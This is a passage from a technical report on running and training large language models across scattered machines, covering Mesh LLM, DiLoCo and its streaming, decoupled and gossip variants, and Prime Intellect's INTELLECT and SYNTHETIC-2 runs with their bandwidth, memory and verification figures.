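- Several machines run the model as a pipeline, if it is too big for any one of them.

Mesh LLM's catalogue has more than 40 models, from half a billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to mixture-of-experts models with 235 billion.

The machines connect through Iroh, a networking library whose developers published McKelvey's account. Iroh identifies each machine by a cryptographic key and tries to open a direct, encrypted connection to it, even if both machines are behind home routers. If that fails, the traffic goes through one of two relay servers in different regions. No central server assigns the work. The machines exchange data on which models and GPUs they have and how long messages take to arrive. Users can join a public mesh or set up a private one.

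Block, a payments company, has built Mesh LLM into Buzz, a workspace where people and AI agents work together. Iroh's *Buzz* explains that members of a Buzz community can choose to share their computers, which then advertise the models they can run. Other members' agents send requests directly to these computers. Buzz's server checks who belongs to the community and helps members find each other's machines, but the requests and answers don't pass through it. Limiting the pool to members avoids some of the problems Petals had with strangers, though the owner of the machine that runs a request could still read it.

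The Buzz account describes only sending requests to a machine that has the whole model, not splitting a model between members. Neither account gives speeds for a local network or the internet. EXO Labs has published no measurements over the internet either, and Weinbach suggests pooling 20 or 30 devices over Wi-Fi but did not test this. The Petals tests therefore remain the better evidence for how a model split between distant homes performs.

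### How distance would change these results

Passing a whole request to another machine works well over the internet because only text has to travel. With a network delay of 35 milliseconds each way, the answer begins about 70 milliseconds later, and the rest arrives almost as fast as the other machine generates it. If four machines in different homes instead ran the model as a pipeline, every token would need four hand-offs, each with the same 35-millisecond delay, adding 70 seconds to a 500-token answer. Mesh LLM can avoid these hand-offs whenever one machine has enough memory for the model.

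The methods behind exo's best results would fail at that distance. With tensor parallelism, Kimi K2 needs roughly 122 exchanges per token, which would take more than 4 seconds. Having one machine read the prompt and another write the reply would fail for lack of bandwidth. For the 8,192-token prompt in the Spark test, the KV cache is about 1 GB at 16 bits per number. A home connection with a 60 Mbit/s upload would need well over two minutes to send it, while the Mac could read the prompt by itself in under six seconds.

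Pipeline parallelism would still work, at a speed that depends on how much memory each machine has. Two Macs in the same room ran Kimi K2 Thinking with llama.cpp at 18.5 tokens per second, or 54 milliseconds per token. If they were in different homes, two network trips of 35 milliseconds each would raise this to about 124 milliseconds, or 8 tokens per second. Holding the same model would take at least 38 laptops with 16 GB each, even with nothing else in memory. The trips alone would then take 1.3 seconds per token, limiting the speed to less than one token per second.

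Splitting a model across machines slows it down even when the machines are close together. The eight Mac minis had 512 GB of memory between them and ran DeepSeek-V3 at 5.37 tokens per second. A single Mac Studio with 512 GB later ran DeepSeek V3.1, a model of the same size, at 21.1 tokens per second. Part of that gain came from the Mac Studio's faster chip and newer software.

People have also found ways to run large models with much less memory. In March, Willison (2026) described experiments in which a computer reads from its solid-state drive only the experts it needs for each token. One person ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. Another ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, or about 14 minutes for a 500-token answer.

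## DiLoCo: training that synchronises rarely

The 5,000-year estimate for training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections assumes that the nodes merge their gradients at every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a form of data parallelism in which each node instead trains alone for dozens or hundreds of steps between merges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *DiLoCo* (2023). They based it on federated averaging, a method for training one model on data that stays on many separate devices.

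### One round of training

All nodes start with the same weights, *θ*. Each round then has four steps:

1. Every node copies the shared weights. The copy on node *m* is *θₘ*.
2. Each node takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, using the AdamW optimizer. These are the inner steps.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones and sends the difference, called a pseudo-gradient: *Δₘ* = *θ* − *θₘ*.
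4. The nodes average the *M* pseudo-gradients, *Δ* = (1/*M*) Σ *Δₘ*, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. This is the outer step.

The simplest outer optimizer would subtract *Δ* from *θ*, which gives the plain average of the nodes' weights. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and the new shared weight is 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total, *v*, of the changes from earlier rounds. A common way to write it is:

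*v* ← *μv* + *Δ*

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*(*Δ* + *μv*)

Here *η* sets the size of the outer step and *μ* sets how much of the earlier movement carries over. If the weight in the example also fell in earlier rounds, momentum pushes it down further.

A pseudo-gradient contains one number for every weight, so each merge sends as much data as it would with an ordinary gradient. But the nodes merge only once every *H* steps, so total traffic falls *H*-fold. With 500 inner steps, the 5,000 years of communication would shrink to about ten years.

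DiLoCo produces a different model from ordinary data parallelism. In data parallelism, all nodes calculate their gradients from identical weights, so the average equals the gradient that one machine would get from the whole batch. In DiLoCo, the nodes have identical weights only at the first inner step of each round. After that, each node updates its own copy and the copies drift apart, so averaging them may not give the weights that joint training would have reached.

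### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues ran their main test on a model with 150 million parameters. They first trained it for 24,000 ordinary steps, then for another 64,000 steps on eight nodes that merged every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. The table compares the results by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Method | Computing and text used | Time | Perplexity |
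|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batches 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 nodes | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One node, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism with the same amount of computation and time, while communicating 500 times less. It did worse than a single node that took all the steps one after another, but the single node took eight times as long.

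Merging every 1,000 inner steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving each node a different kind of text also made little difference by the end of training.

The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, which was small even for 2023. Prime Intellect, a company that later used DiLoCo to train its INTELLECT-1 model, repeated the experiments and extended them to a model about three times as large. It also trained a model across three countries on two continents, with the chips busy 90–95% of the time.

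### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, the links between nodes are idle for hundreds of steps. The nodes then send everything at once, and the chips wait for the merge to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to spread out and shrink this burst.

In **partial synchronisation**, the nodes merge a few layers at a time instead of the whole model. With 100 inner steps and a model in two parts, they might merge one part at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each part still gets 100 inner steps between merges, so total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic is lower. For a 24-layer model merged three layers at a time, the peak falls eightfold.

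**Overlap with computation.** The nodes keep training while the messages travel. When the merged layers arrive a few steps later, each node blends them with its own newer version:

*θₘ* ← *αθₘ* + (1 − *α*)*θ*

An *α* of 0.5 gives both versions equal weight. Delays of up to ten inner steps raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

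**4-bit messages.** The nodes send each number in the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits instead of 32, then add them up at full precision. This did not visibly harm the model. Sending only some of the numbers and treating the rest as zero did more harm. Epoch AI notes that SparseLoCo, the method used for the later Covenant-72B run, still combines both kinds of compression.

In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion training tokens, the combined method reached the same loss as ordinary data parallelism, 2.45. It sent 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. Merging every 100 steps cut the data sent by a factor of 100, and using shorter numbers cut it by a further factor of 4.

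The often-quoted hundredfold saving is in bandwidth, the speed the links need. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s. That is modest between data centres, but 17 to 83 times a typical home upload speed. Most of the training tests used only two nodes.

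In the DeepSeek-V3 estimate, 4-bit messages and 100 inner steps would cut the communication time 800-fold, to between six and seven years. With 500 inner steps, it would be about 15 months.

### The cost of adding nodes

A pool of small machines would need far more than two nodes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the number of nodes affects quality. They trained models of up to 2.4B parameters on one, two, four and eight nodes, with 30 inner steps and 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the batch size and learning rates separately for each setup, then used the results to choose settings for 4B and 10B models. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism, so a plus sign means a worse model.

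| Model | Loss, data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335M | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4B | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10B | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

DiLoCo on one node saves no communication, but its outer step improves the model slightly. Each doubling of nodes beyond two makes the model worse. Up to 2.4B parameters, this penalty shrinks as the model grows. The two largest models don't clearly continue that trend, since the penalty for four nodes was slightly larger at 10B than at 4B.

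These results seem to contradict the 2023 test, in which DiLoCo on eight nodes beat data parallelism. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. Charles and colleagues found that very large batches harm ordinary data parallelism more than DiLoCo. The 2023 comparison used a batch eight times the usual size. When each method uses its best batch size, data parallelism beats DiLoCo on eight nodes.

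Epoch AI interprets the study to mean that going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. It then "naively" extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as many FLOP as centralised training to reach the same quality. The figure follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by 1.5. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6.

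The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data gives a higher figure. For a model with *N* parameters on *M* nodes, the loss is approximately

*L* = 19.2 × *N*^(−0.0985) × *M*^(0.0116)

With *M* nodes, the model has to grow by a factor of *M*^(0.0116/0.0985) to cancel the effect of the extra nodes. A larger model is also trained on proportionally more text, so the computation grows with the square of that factor, about *M*^0.236. That is 1.6 times the computation for 8 nodes and nearly 9 times for 10,000.

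Neither figure is reliable, because Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight nodes. They also tried other formulas, and the one that best predicted the held-out results puts the number of nodes in the exponent of *N*:

*L* = *A* × *N*^(*α* + *βM*) + *C*

Larger models do better only if the exponent is negative, and each extra node brings it closer to zero. If using eight nodes makes results about 2% worse, the exponent reaches zero at roughly a thousand nodes or fewer, and beyond that larger models would do worse than smaller ones. That is implausible, so this formula can't describe 10,000 nodes either. Two formulas that fit eight nodes well give very different predictions for 10,000.

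The 2023 experiments included one test with 64 nodes, where each added node brought its own computing power and text. Perplexity was 15.02 with 8 nodes, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Going from 8 nodes to 64 used eight times the computation and improved perplexity by 0.4%.

Large pools also leave each node with too little work, because the nodes divide one batch between them at each inner step. Llama's batches of 4 million tokens would give each of 10,000 nodes 400 tokens, less than a fifth of one passage in the tests by Charles and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million would give each node about three passages. A larger batch gives the nodes more to do, but the best batch size grows much more slowly than the number of nodes. By the fitted formula, it grows only about 11-fold when the number of nodes grows 1,250-fold, from 8 to 10,000.

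The penalty might still be smaller than these extrapolations suggest. It may shrink as models grow, and a pool of 10,000 machines need not be 10,000 separate nodes. If each copy of the model were split across 100 machines, there would be only 100 copies to merge, and by Epoch AI's rule, training would take about 2.5 times the computation.

### Failures and uneven machines

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all nodes to keep pace, so a slow or broken node can hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each node, called a learner, trains at its own speed and exchanges parts of the model with a central program called the syncer. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights and the outer optimizer's running totals.

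The syncer can merge a part of the model as soon as a minimum number of learners have reported, which was just one in most tests. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It then gives each learner's contribution a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

The more text a learner has processed since the last merge, the more it counts in the next one. After a short interruption, a learner continues with slightly outdated weights and catches up through the normal merges. After a long interruption, it copies another learner's weights and optimizer data.

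Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its available chip time on useful training. The figure for data parallelism was 58% when it could continue on the remaining chips and 27% when it had to stop. They also trained a 5B model on a trillion tokens under the simulated failures. Its average test scores were 69.8 for text and 58.6 for images, close to the 70.1 and 58.7 of ordinary training without failures.

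Failures would do more harm in a pool of home computers, because a failed chip in the simulation removes only a small part of a learner, while a home computer that shuts down removes a whole node. The computer would have to copy 12 GB from a peer to rejoin the training of a 1B-parameter model after a long absence, which takes 27 minutes at 60 Mbit/s.

To test uneven hardware, the team ran half of the learners on one generation of Google's TPU chips and half on another. The slowest were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips were productive 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting slightly longer for more learners brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully productive. An 18% difference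 is small compared with the gap between an old laptop and a gaming computer, so the test is weak evidence of how well this would work in a pool that mixes the two.

The team also changed how the syncer merges pseudo-gradients. Pseudo-gradients from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged, and the result shrinks as learners are added. Averaging their lengths and directions separately avoids this shrinkage. With 16 learners, doing so for everything except the embedding table raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6. Better merging could reduce the penalty for extra nodes, though this test also used far fewer than 10,000.

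Most of these results come from simulated failures on roughly a thousand real chips, but the team also trained a 12B model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links between regions ran at 2–5 Gbit/s and that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. The learners ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre. The speedup over conventional training is less informative, because nobody would attempt conventional training over such links, and the technical paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived.

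This run shows that eight groups of data-centre chips can train together over links that many data centres already have. It is much weaker evidence that home computers could do the same, because even the slowest link was over 30 times as fast as a typical home upload.

Slower machines need less bandwidth because each step leaves more time to send the messages. In the team's simulation of a 5B model at eight sites, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time with 4-bit messages required 0.84 Gbit/s if each step took one second, and 0.17 Gbit/s if it took five. With five-second steps, 0.05 Gbit/s was enough to keep the chips busy half the time, which is just within a typical home upload speed of 0.06 Gbit/s. Shortening the messages further is harder. In a test with a 2B model, using 4 bits per number raised the loss by 0.09%, but using 2 bits raised it by 32%.

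### Merging without a global average

Decoupled DiLoCo depends on a central syncer. Without one, the nodes can average their pseudo-gradients by passing pieces around a ring, but the slowest link then limits the speed of the merge, and one broken link can abort it.

Chips can spend most of their time waiting for merges to finish. If eight nodes train a 1.5B model over 100 Mbit/s links and send 16 bits per number, each node has to send about 42 gigabits per merge, which takes seven minutes. If the 100 inner steps between merges take four minutes, the chips are busy only 36% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth raises this to 53%.

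*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the exact average with an approximate one. In gossip averaging, each node averages its copy of the model with that of one randomly chosen partner at a time. The copies stay close but don't become identical, and a failed exchange only makes the averaging less thorough.

The method splits the merge into two steps. The nodes average the weights from the previous round in the background while they train on the next one. At the end of the round, they can also average their latest changes, but they have to wait for this to finish. Each node then applies its latest change to the averaged weights. Unlike Streaming DiLoCo, the method doesn't apply outdated changes, but each node starts its round from its own version of the weights, which makes the changes noisier.

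Koneputugodage and colleagues calculate how far the copies can drift apart in a simplified case. Compared with ordinary DiLoCo, the upper limit on their average squared distance is larger by a factor of

*F* = 1 + *ρ₂* / (1 − *ρ₁*)

Here *ρ₁* is the share of disagreement that remains after the background averaging, and *ρ₂* is the share that remains after the averaging that nodes wait for. Each is 0 for a full average across all nodes and 1 for no averaging. With a full average in the background and no waiting, *F* is 2. Adding an exchange with one partner at the end brings *F* to between 1.5 and 2.

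In tests on models of up to about 1.5B parameters, the method kept the chips substantially busier than DiLoCo did, and training progress was similar. The background averaging still sends as much data as before, so if the link is too slow for it to finish within the round, the nodes would still have to wait.

### A full copy on every node

All these versions of DiLoCo reduce communication, but every node must still hold the whole model and everything needed to train it. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter. DiLoCo raises this to 24 by adding 4 bytes for the last shared weights and 4 for the outer optimizer's running total. An 8B model then needs 192 GB per node, and a 70B model needs 1,680 GB, or 21 GPUs with 80 GB each.

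Streaming DiLoCo can keep nearly all of the extra data in a computer's main memory, because the chip needs only the part it is about to merge. Decoupled DiLoCo moves the extra data to the syncer. Neither method reduces the original 16 bytes.

A laptop with 16 GB of memory could therefore train a model of at most about 1B parameters, even with nothing else in memory and the extra data stored elsewhere. A gaming card with 24 GB could train one of up to 1.5B. A home connection is fast enough for models this small. Sending and receiving 4-bit pseudo-gradients for a 1B model takes a little over two minutes at 60 Mbit/s, and this happens only once every 100 steps or more.

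Adding laptops would not raise this limit, because each new node needs its own full copy of the model. Several machines can share a copy and act as one node, but they then have to exchange data within every training step. Each learner in Google's 12B run was such a group of data-centre chips, with fast links between them.

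## Prime Intellect's INTELLECT runs

Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and tools for training AI models, has used DiLoCo outside the laboratory, over real internet connections. In 2024 and 2025 it trained models and generated data on servers and graphics cards that outside contributors supplied. It then trained its largest model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

### OpenDiLoCo: four servers in three countries

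*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four cloud servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each server had eight H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory, and the links between servers ran at 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The servers worked alone for 500 steps, or about 67 minutes, then spent about five minutes merging. Merging took only 6.9% of the time, though the fastest server also had to wait for the others.

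Such rare merging made the model worse. In a comparison at the same model size, ordinary data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo on four servers reached 10.76 when they merged every 125 steps and 11.14 when they merged every 500, as in the international run.

### INTELLECT-1: ten billion parameters on three continents

INTELLECT-1 was nine times as large. Thirty companies and individuals supplied servers in five countries (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The run lasted 42 days and trained the model on 1 trillion tokens. It began with four servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, and grew to as many as 14 servers, or 112 GPUs, at once.

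Each node spread its copy of the model over its eight GPUs. The nodes took 100 inner steps between merges, a cautious choice after the OpenDiLoCo results, and sent their pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per number instead of 32. To do this, the software divided the range within six standard deviations of the average into 256 intervals and sent only which interval each number fell in. The receiving node converted these back to 32 bits before adding them, which limited rounding errors. Merging every 100 steps instead of every step, with messages a quarter as long, cut the traffic 400-fold.

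The nodes merged their updates by passing them around a ring. Links ran at 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s and sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason. A background program kept measuring them and arranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

| Location of the nodes | Computing between merges | Median time to merge | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 min | 1.7 min | 96% |
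| United States and Europe | 38 min | 6.4 min | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 38 min | 7.8 min | 83% |

Some global merges took twice as long as the median, which raised the average to about 10 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues blame part of the delay on the virtual private network that connected the nodes, so better networking software could probably have shortened it.

Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed during a merge, the others retried the merge without it. They could continue because each had a full copy of the model. But when four of 12 nodes disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy to keep training stable.

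A new node first had to copy the model and optimizer data from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The team tried letting the other nodes continue training during the copy, but the loss rose slightly in the new nodes' first steps, so the team paused the whole run each time a node joined. This was practical because new nodes joined only every few days. A run on a pool of home computers that switch on and off daily would be paused most of the time.

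### The same run on home connections

At 8 bits per number, the pseudo-gradient of a 10B model takes up 10 GB. To merge it around a ring of 14 nodes, each node has to send

2 × (13 ÷ 14) × 10 GB × 8 ≈ 149 Gbit

The median global merge needed about 320 Mbit/s from each node. At a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, the same merge would take 41 minutes, longer than the 38 minutes of computing between merges.

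A home computer would also take far longer than 38 minutes to do the computing. Merging would then be a smaller share of the time, but the whole run would last much longer. Memory is an even harder limit. Ordinary training of a 10B model takes 160 GB, not counting working space, and each INTELLECT-1 server had 640 GB of GPU memory. A computer joining the run would also have to copy about 120 GB of weights and optimizer data from a peer, which would take more than four hours if the peer had a home connection.

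### How good INTELLECT-1 was

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the model with others that companies had trained in data centres. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
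| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 trillion | 54.8 | 82.6 | 59.8 |

INTELLECT-1 was about as good as LLaMA 7B, a smaller model from 2023, and clearly worse than LLaMA 13B. INTELLECT-1's training text included newer datasets that the LLaMA models lacked, which should have helped it. Nobody trained the same model on the same text in one data centre, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap came from distributing the training.

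Epoch AI estimates that the run used 6 × 10²² FLOP and that the model's general ability is close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used a similar amount of computation. By this measure, scattering the work did not make training much less efficient. The largest models of 2025 used at least a thousand times as much computation.

### INTELLECT-2: contributors generate, a central cluster trains

The next run switched to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and the nodes that do it don't have to exchange anything with each other. Prime Intellect argued that this makes reinforcement learning better suited to scattered machines than ordinary pre-training.

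Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, an openly available 32B model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Each round had four steps:

1. A trusted central cluster published the latest weights.
2. Contributors' nodes downloaded them and wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming.
3. The nodes scored the attempts and uploaded them, and validators checked the uploads.
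4. The cluster used the accepted attempts to update the weights eight times.

A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. The prompt also asked the model to think for a certain number of tokens, and the score fell if it missed this target:

score = points − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over its target therefore scored 0.7.

The training method compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at it. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model can't learn anything from the comparison, so the system discards them and requests more. This adds to the inference work. The contributors' nodes did about four times as much computing as the training cluster, or 4.5 times according to another figure in the same report.

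### Working with slightly old weights

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the nodes would have to wait for new weights after every round, and the cluster for new attempts. Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes both waits by letting the nodes write attempts with weights from earlier rounds. In a test with a 1.5B model, training worked as well with attempts up to four rounds out of date as with fresh ones.

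INTELLECT-2 generated attempts with weights that were two rounds old, so the cluster was almost never idle. A new version of the weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the nodes, and another 22 to 29 minutes passed before the cluster had enough checked attempts for a round. The total delay of 36 to 43 minutes was roughly two rounds, at about 21 or 22 minutes per round.

The weights came to 62 GB, too much for one server to send to every node separately. The cluster cut the file into pieces and sent them to relay servers, and nodes could start downloading before the whole file had reached the relays. Each node spread its requests over several relays, favouring the faster and more reliable ones, then checked that the assembled file matched the original. The team chose not to have nodes pass the weights to each other, because this would have revealed the nodes' internet addresses to strangers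 and made attacks easier.

The average download ran at about 590 Mbit/s. A home with a 100 Mbit/s download speed would need 83 minutes for each version of the model, and the cluster would finish nearly four more rounds in that time. By the time the node had also written its attempts, they would probably be further out of date than any the team had tested. Uploading is no problem, because an attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text.

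### How many nodes took part

Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 nodes, but does not give a source. The technical report doesn't state the number of nodes, but thanks 18 contributors by name. One contributor can run many nodes, so the report neither contradicts nor confirms Epoch AI's figure.

The report also doesn't give a breakdown of the hardware. It describes a mix in which full H100 servers finished their work sooner than weaker machines, and says that consumer graphics cards were good enough for inference. But the nodes ran the model at 16 bits per weight, so each needed about 64 GB for the weights alone. A node built from 24 GB gaming cards would have needed at least three of them.

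Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and nodes could leave without interrupting the run. But the pool depended on central servers to find nodes and assign their tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues described these servers as possible single points of failure and planned to replace them with a directory shared among the participants, like the one in Petals.

### Checking work from strangers

Contributors could have saved effort by running a smaller model or making up results. The main defence was TOPLOC, a method for checking which model processed a text. While generating text, a node records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. This slows generation by about 1%. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. The comparison allows for small differences between types of GPU but detects an altered or quantized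 model.

Checking is up to 100 times as fast as writing because the validator can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. Validators also checked only a random sample of the uploads, usually within a minute. INTELLECT-2 could hold results until a validator had checked them, which would be harder in Petals, where a person is waiting for each token.

Other tests covered ways of cheating that the fingerprints would miss:

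- **Using a small model to write.** A node could let a small model write the text and then run the large one over it to get the right fingerprints. Validators looked for too many tokens that the large model considered unlikely.
- **Stopping early.** An attempt had to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave at least a 10% probability to stopping.
- **Choosing easy problems.** A formula based on the node's address, the round and its number of earlier uploads determined which problems it got.

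If an upload failed, the node lost its reward and its place in the pool. The weakest point seems to be the scores, which the nodes calculated themselves. The report describes only a check that the scores were within the allowed range, which would not catch a wrong answer that a node had marked as correct.

### A small gain over the starting model

The runs took two weeks. The table compares the result with QwQ-32B, in percent.

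| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, advanced science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest improvement, 2.2 points on AIME 2024, is less than one extra problem on a 30-problem test. The model also didn't learn to keep to the requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to the starting model, which had already been through so much reinforcement learning that it was hard to improve further. Their test with old weights supports this explanation, because the delay did no visible harm, but the test used a much smaller model.

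INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that strangers' machines can supply usable attempts to a central trainer, but not that they could do the training itself. At 16 bytes per parameter, the central cluster needed over 500 GB of memory just for the data structures used to train the model.

### SYNTHETIC-2: pipelines of contributors' GPUs

Each INTELLECT-2 node had to hold the whole model. For SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate four million worked solutions for training other models, Prime Intellect wanted to include DeepSeek-R1, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3. The company's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes a pipeline that splits a model across devices. The last device picks each token and sends it back to the first, and several batches move through the pipeline at once to keep the devices busy.

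The system grouped GPUs of similar speed and tried to keep each group's members close together. If a GPU failed, the system dissolved its group and gave the work to others. Restarting a piece of work is acceptable in a project that generates data in bulk, but not in Petals.

According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs took part over three days. They included 392 H200s and 344 H100s, all in eight-GPU servers, and many RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards, so data-centre GPUs made up at least 59% of the total. If all the other GPUs were gaming cards with 24 GB, the H200s and H100s would have had about 87% of the memory.

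The company's example for DeepSeek-R1 uses either one server with eight H200s or two servers with eight A100s or H100s each, but the accompanying settings allow only the single server. Contributors also ran three smaller models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which fit far more easily on gaming cards. The results therefore don't show that gaming cards in different homes ran DeepSeek-R1, and the company gives no speeds for that arrangement.

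SYNTHETIC-2 also extended TOPLOC to pipelines. The validator accepts the whole group's work if the final result passes. Otherwise, it checks each stage in turn to find the first faulty node. A new test lets the validator reproduce the random choice of each token. Checking typically took 25 times less compute than generating the text.

The system penalised nodes 37 times in four million results, and Prime Intellect reports this as its false-alarm rate. The low rate is reassuring for honest contributors, but it doesn't measure how many dishonest results went undetected.

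### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

Prime Intellect planned to use the SYNTHETIC-2 problems in another reinforcement learning run on scattered machines, and mentioned an upcoming model, INTELLECT-3. But it trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 H200s in 64 connected servers. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starting from GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters. The resulting model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024.

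Neither their report nor the company's announcement explains why the contributors' machines were left out. Senghaas and colleagues do say that they used 400 Gbit/s links because the slowest exchanges between the GPUs that update the weights limit the speed of training. Before each run, the team tested the network and looked for slow servers. But Prime Intellect had also updated INTELLECT-2's weights in a central cluster, so the need for fast links between those GPUs doesn't explain why it moved the inference there too.

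The model's size may partly explain this. At 16 bits each, its weights take up 212 GB. Sending them at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take 48 minutes instead of 14, and each inference node would need at least three H100s or nine 24 GB gaming cards. The attempts were also longer, often tens of thousands of tokens. In the central cluster, nodes could pause mid-attempt, load new weights and continue, which kept the attempts more up to date.

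Prime Intellect may also have had a commercial reason, since *INTELLECT-3* presents the model as an example of what customers can build with the software and infrastructure that the company sells. The same announcement says INTELLECT-2 convinced the company that reinforcement learning should always be asynchronous. Asynchronous training had hidden delays from slow internet connections, and it also keeps GPUs busy inside a data centre while the longest attempts finish. Senghaas and colleagues say the inference software could still work across several clusters, so the design would allow a return to scattered machines.

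### The company in 2026

Prime Intellect has since grown into a supplier of AI infrastructure. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that the company raised $130 million in July and had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue. The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* describes it as a "neocloud" (a newer kind of cloud company that specialises in AI) valued at $1 billion.

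Prime Intellect's recent research has focused on AI agents. Posts from spring 2026, listed in the index Plushcap, describe a partnership to train agents that use web browsers and a system that creates practice tasks for agents. In August the company launched Prime Agent, a coding agent. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents rewrote the program in two weeks, using the company's inference service and over 10,000 isolated environments for running code. None of these announcements describes a new training run on contributors' machines.

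## Covenant-72B: compressed updates between untrusted participants

Covenant-72B was more open to strangers than the INTELLECT runs. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval and contribute updates to the model's weights, which INTELLECT-2 had left entirely to a trusted cluster. The company Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency.

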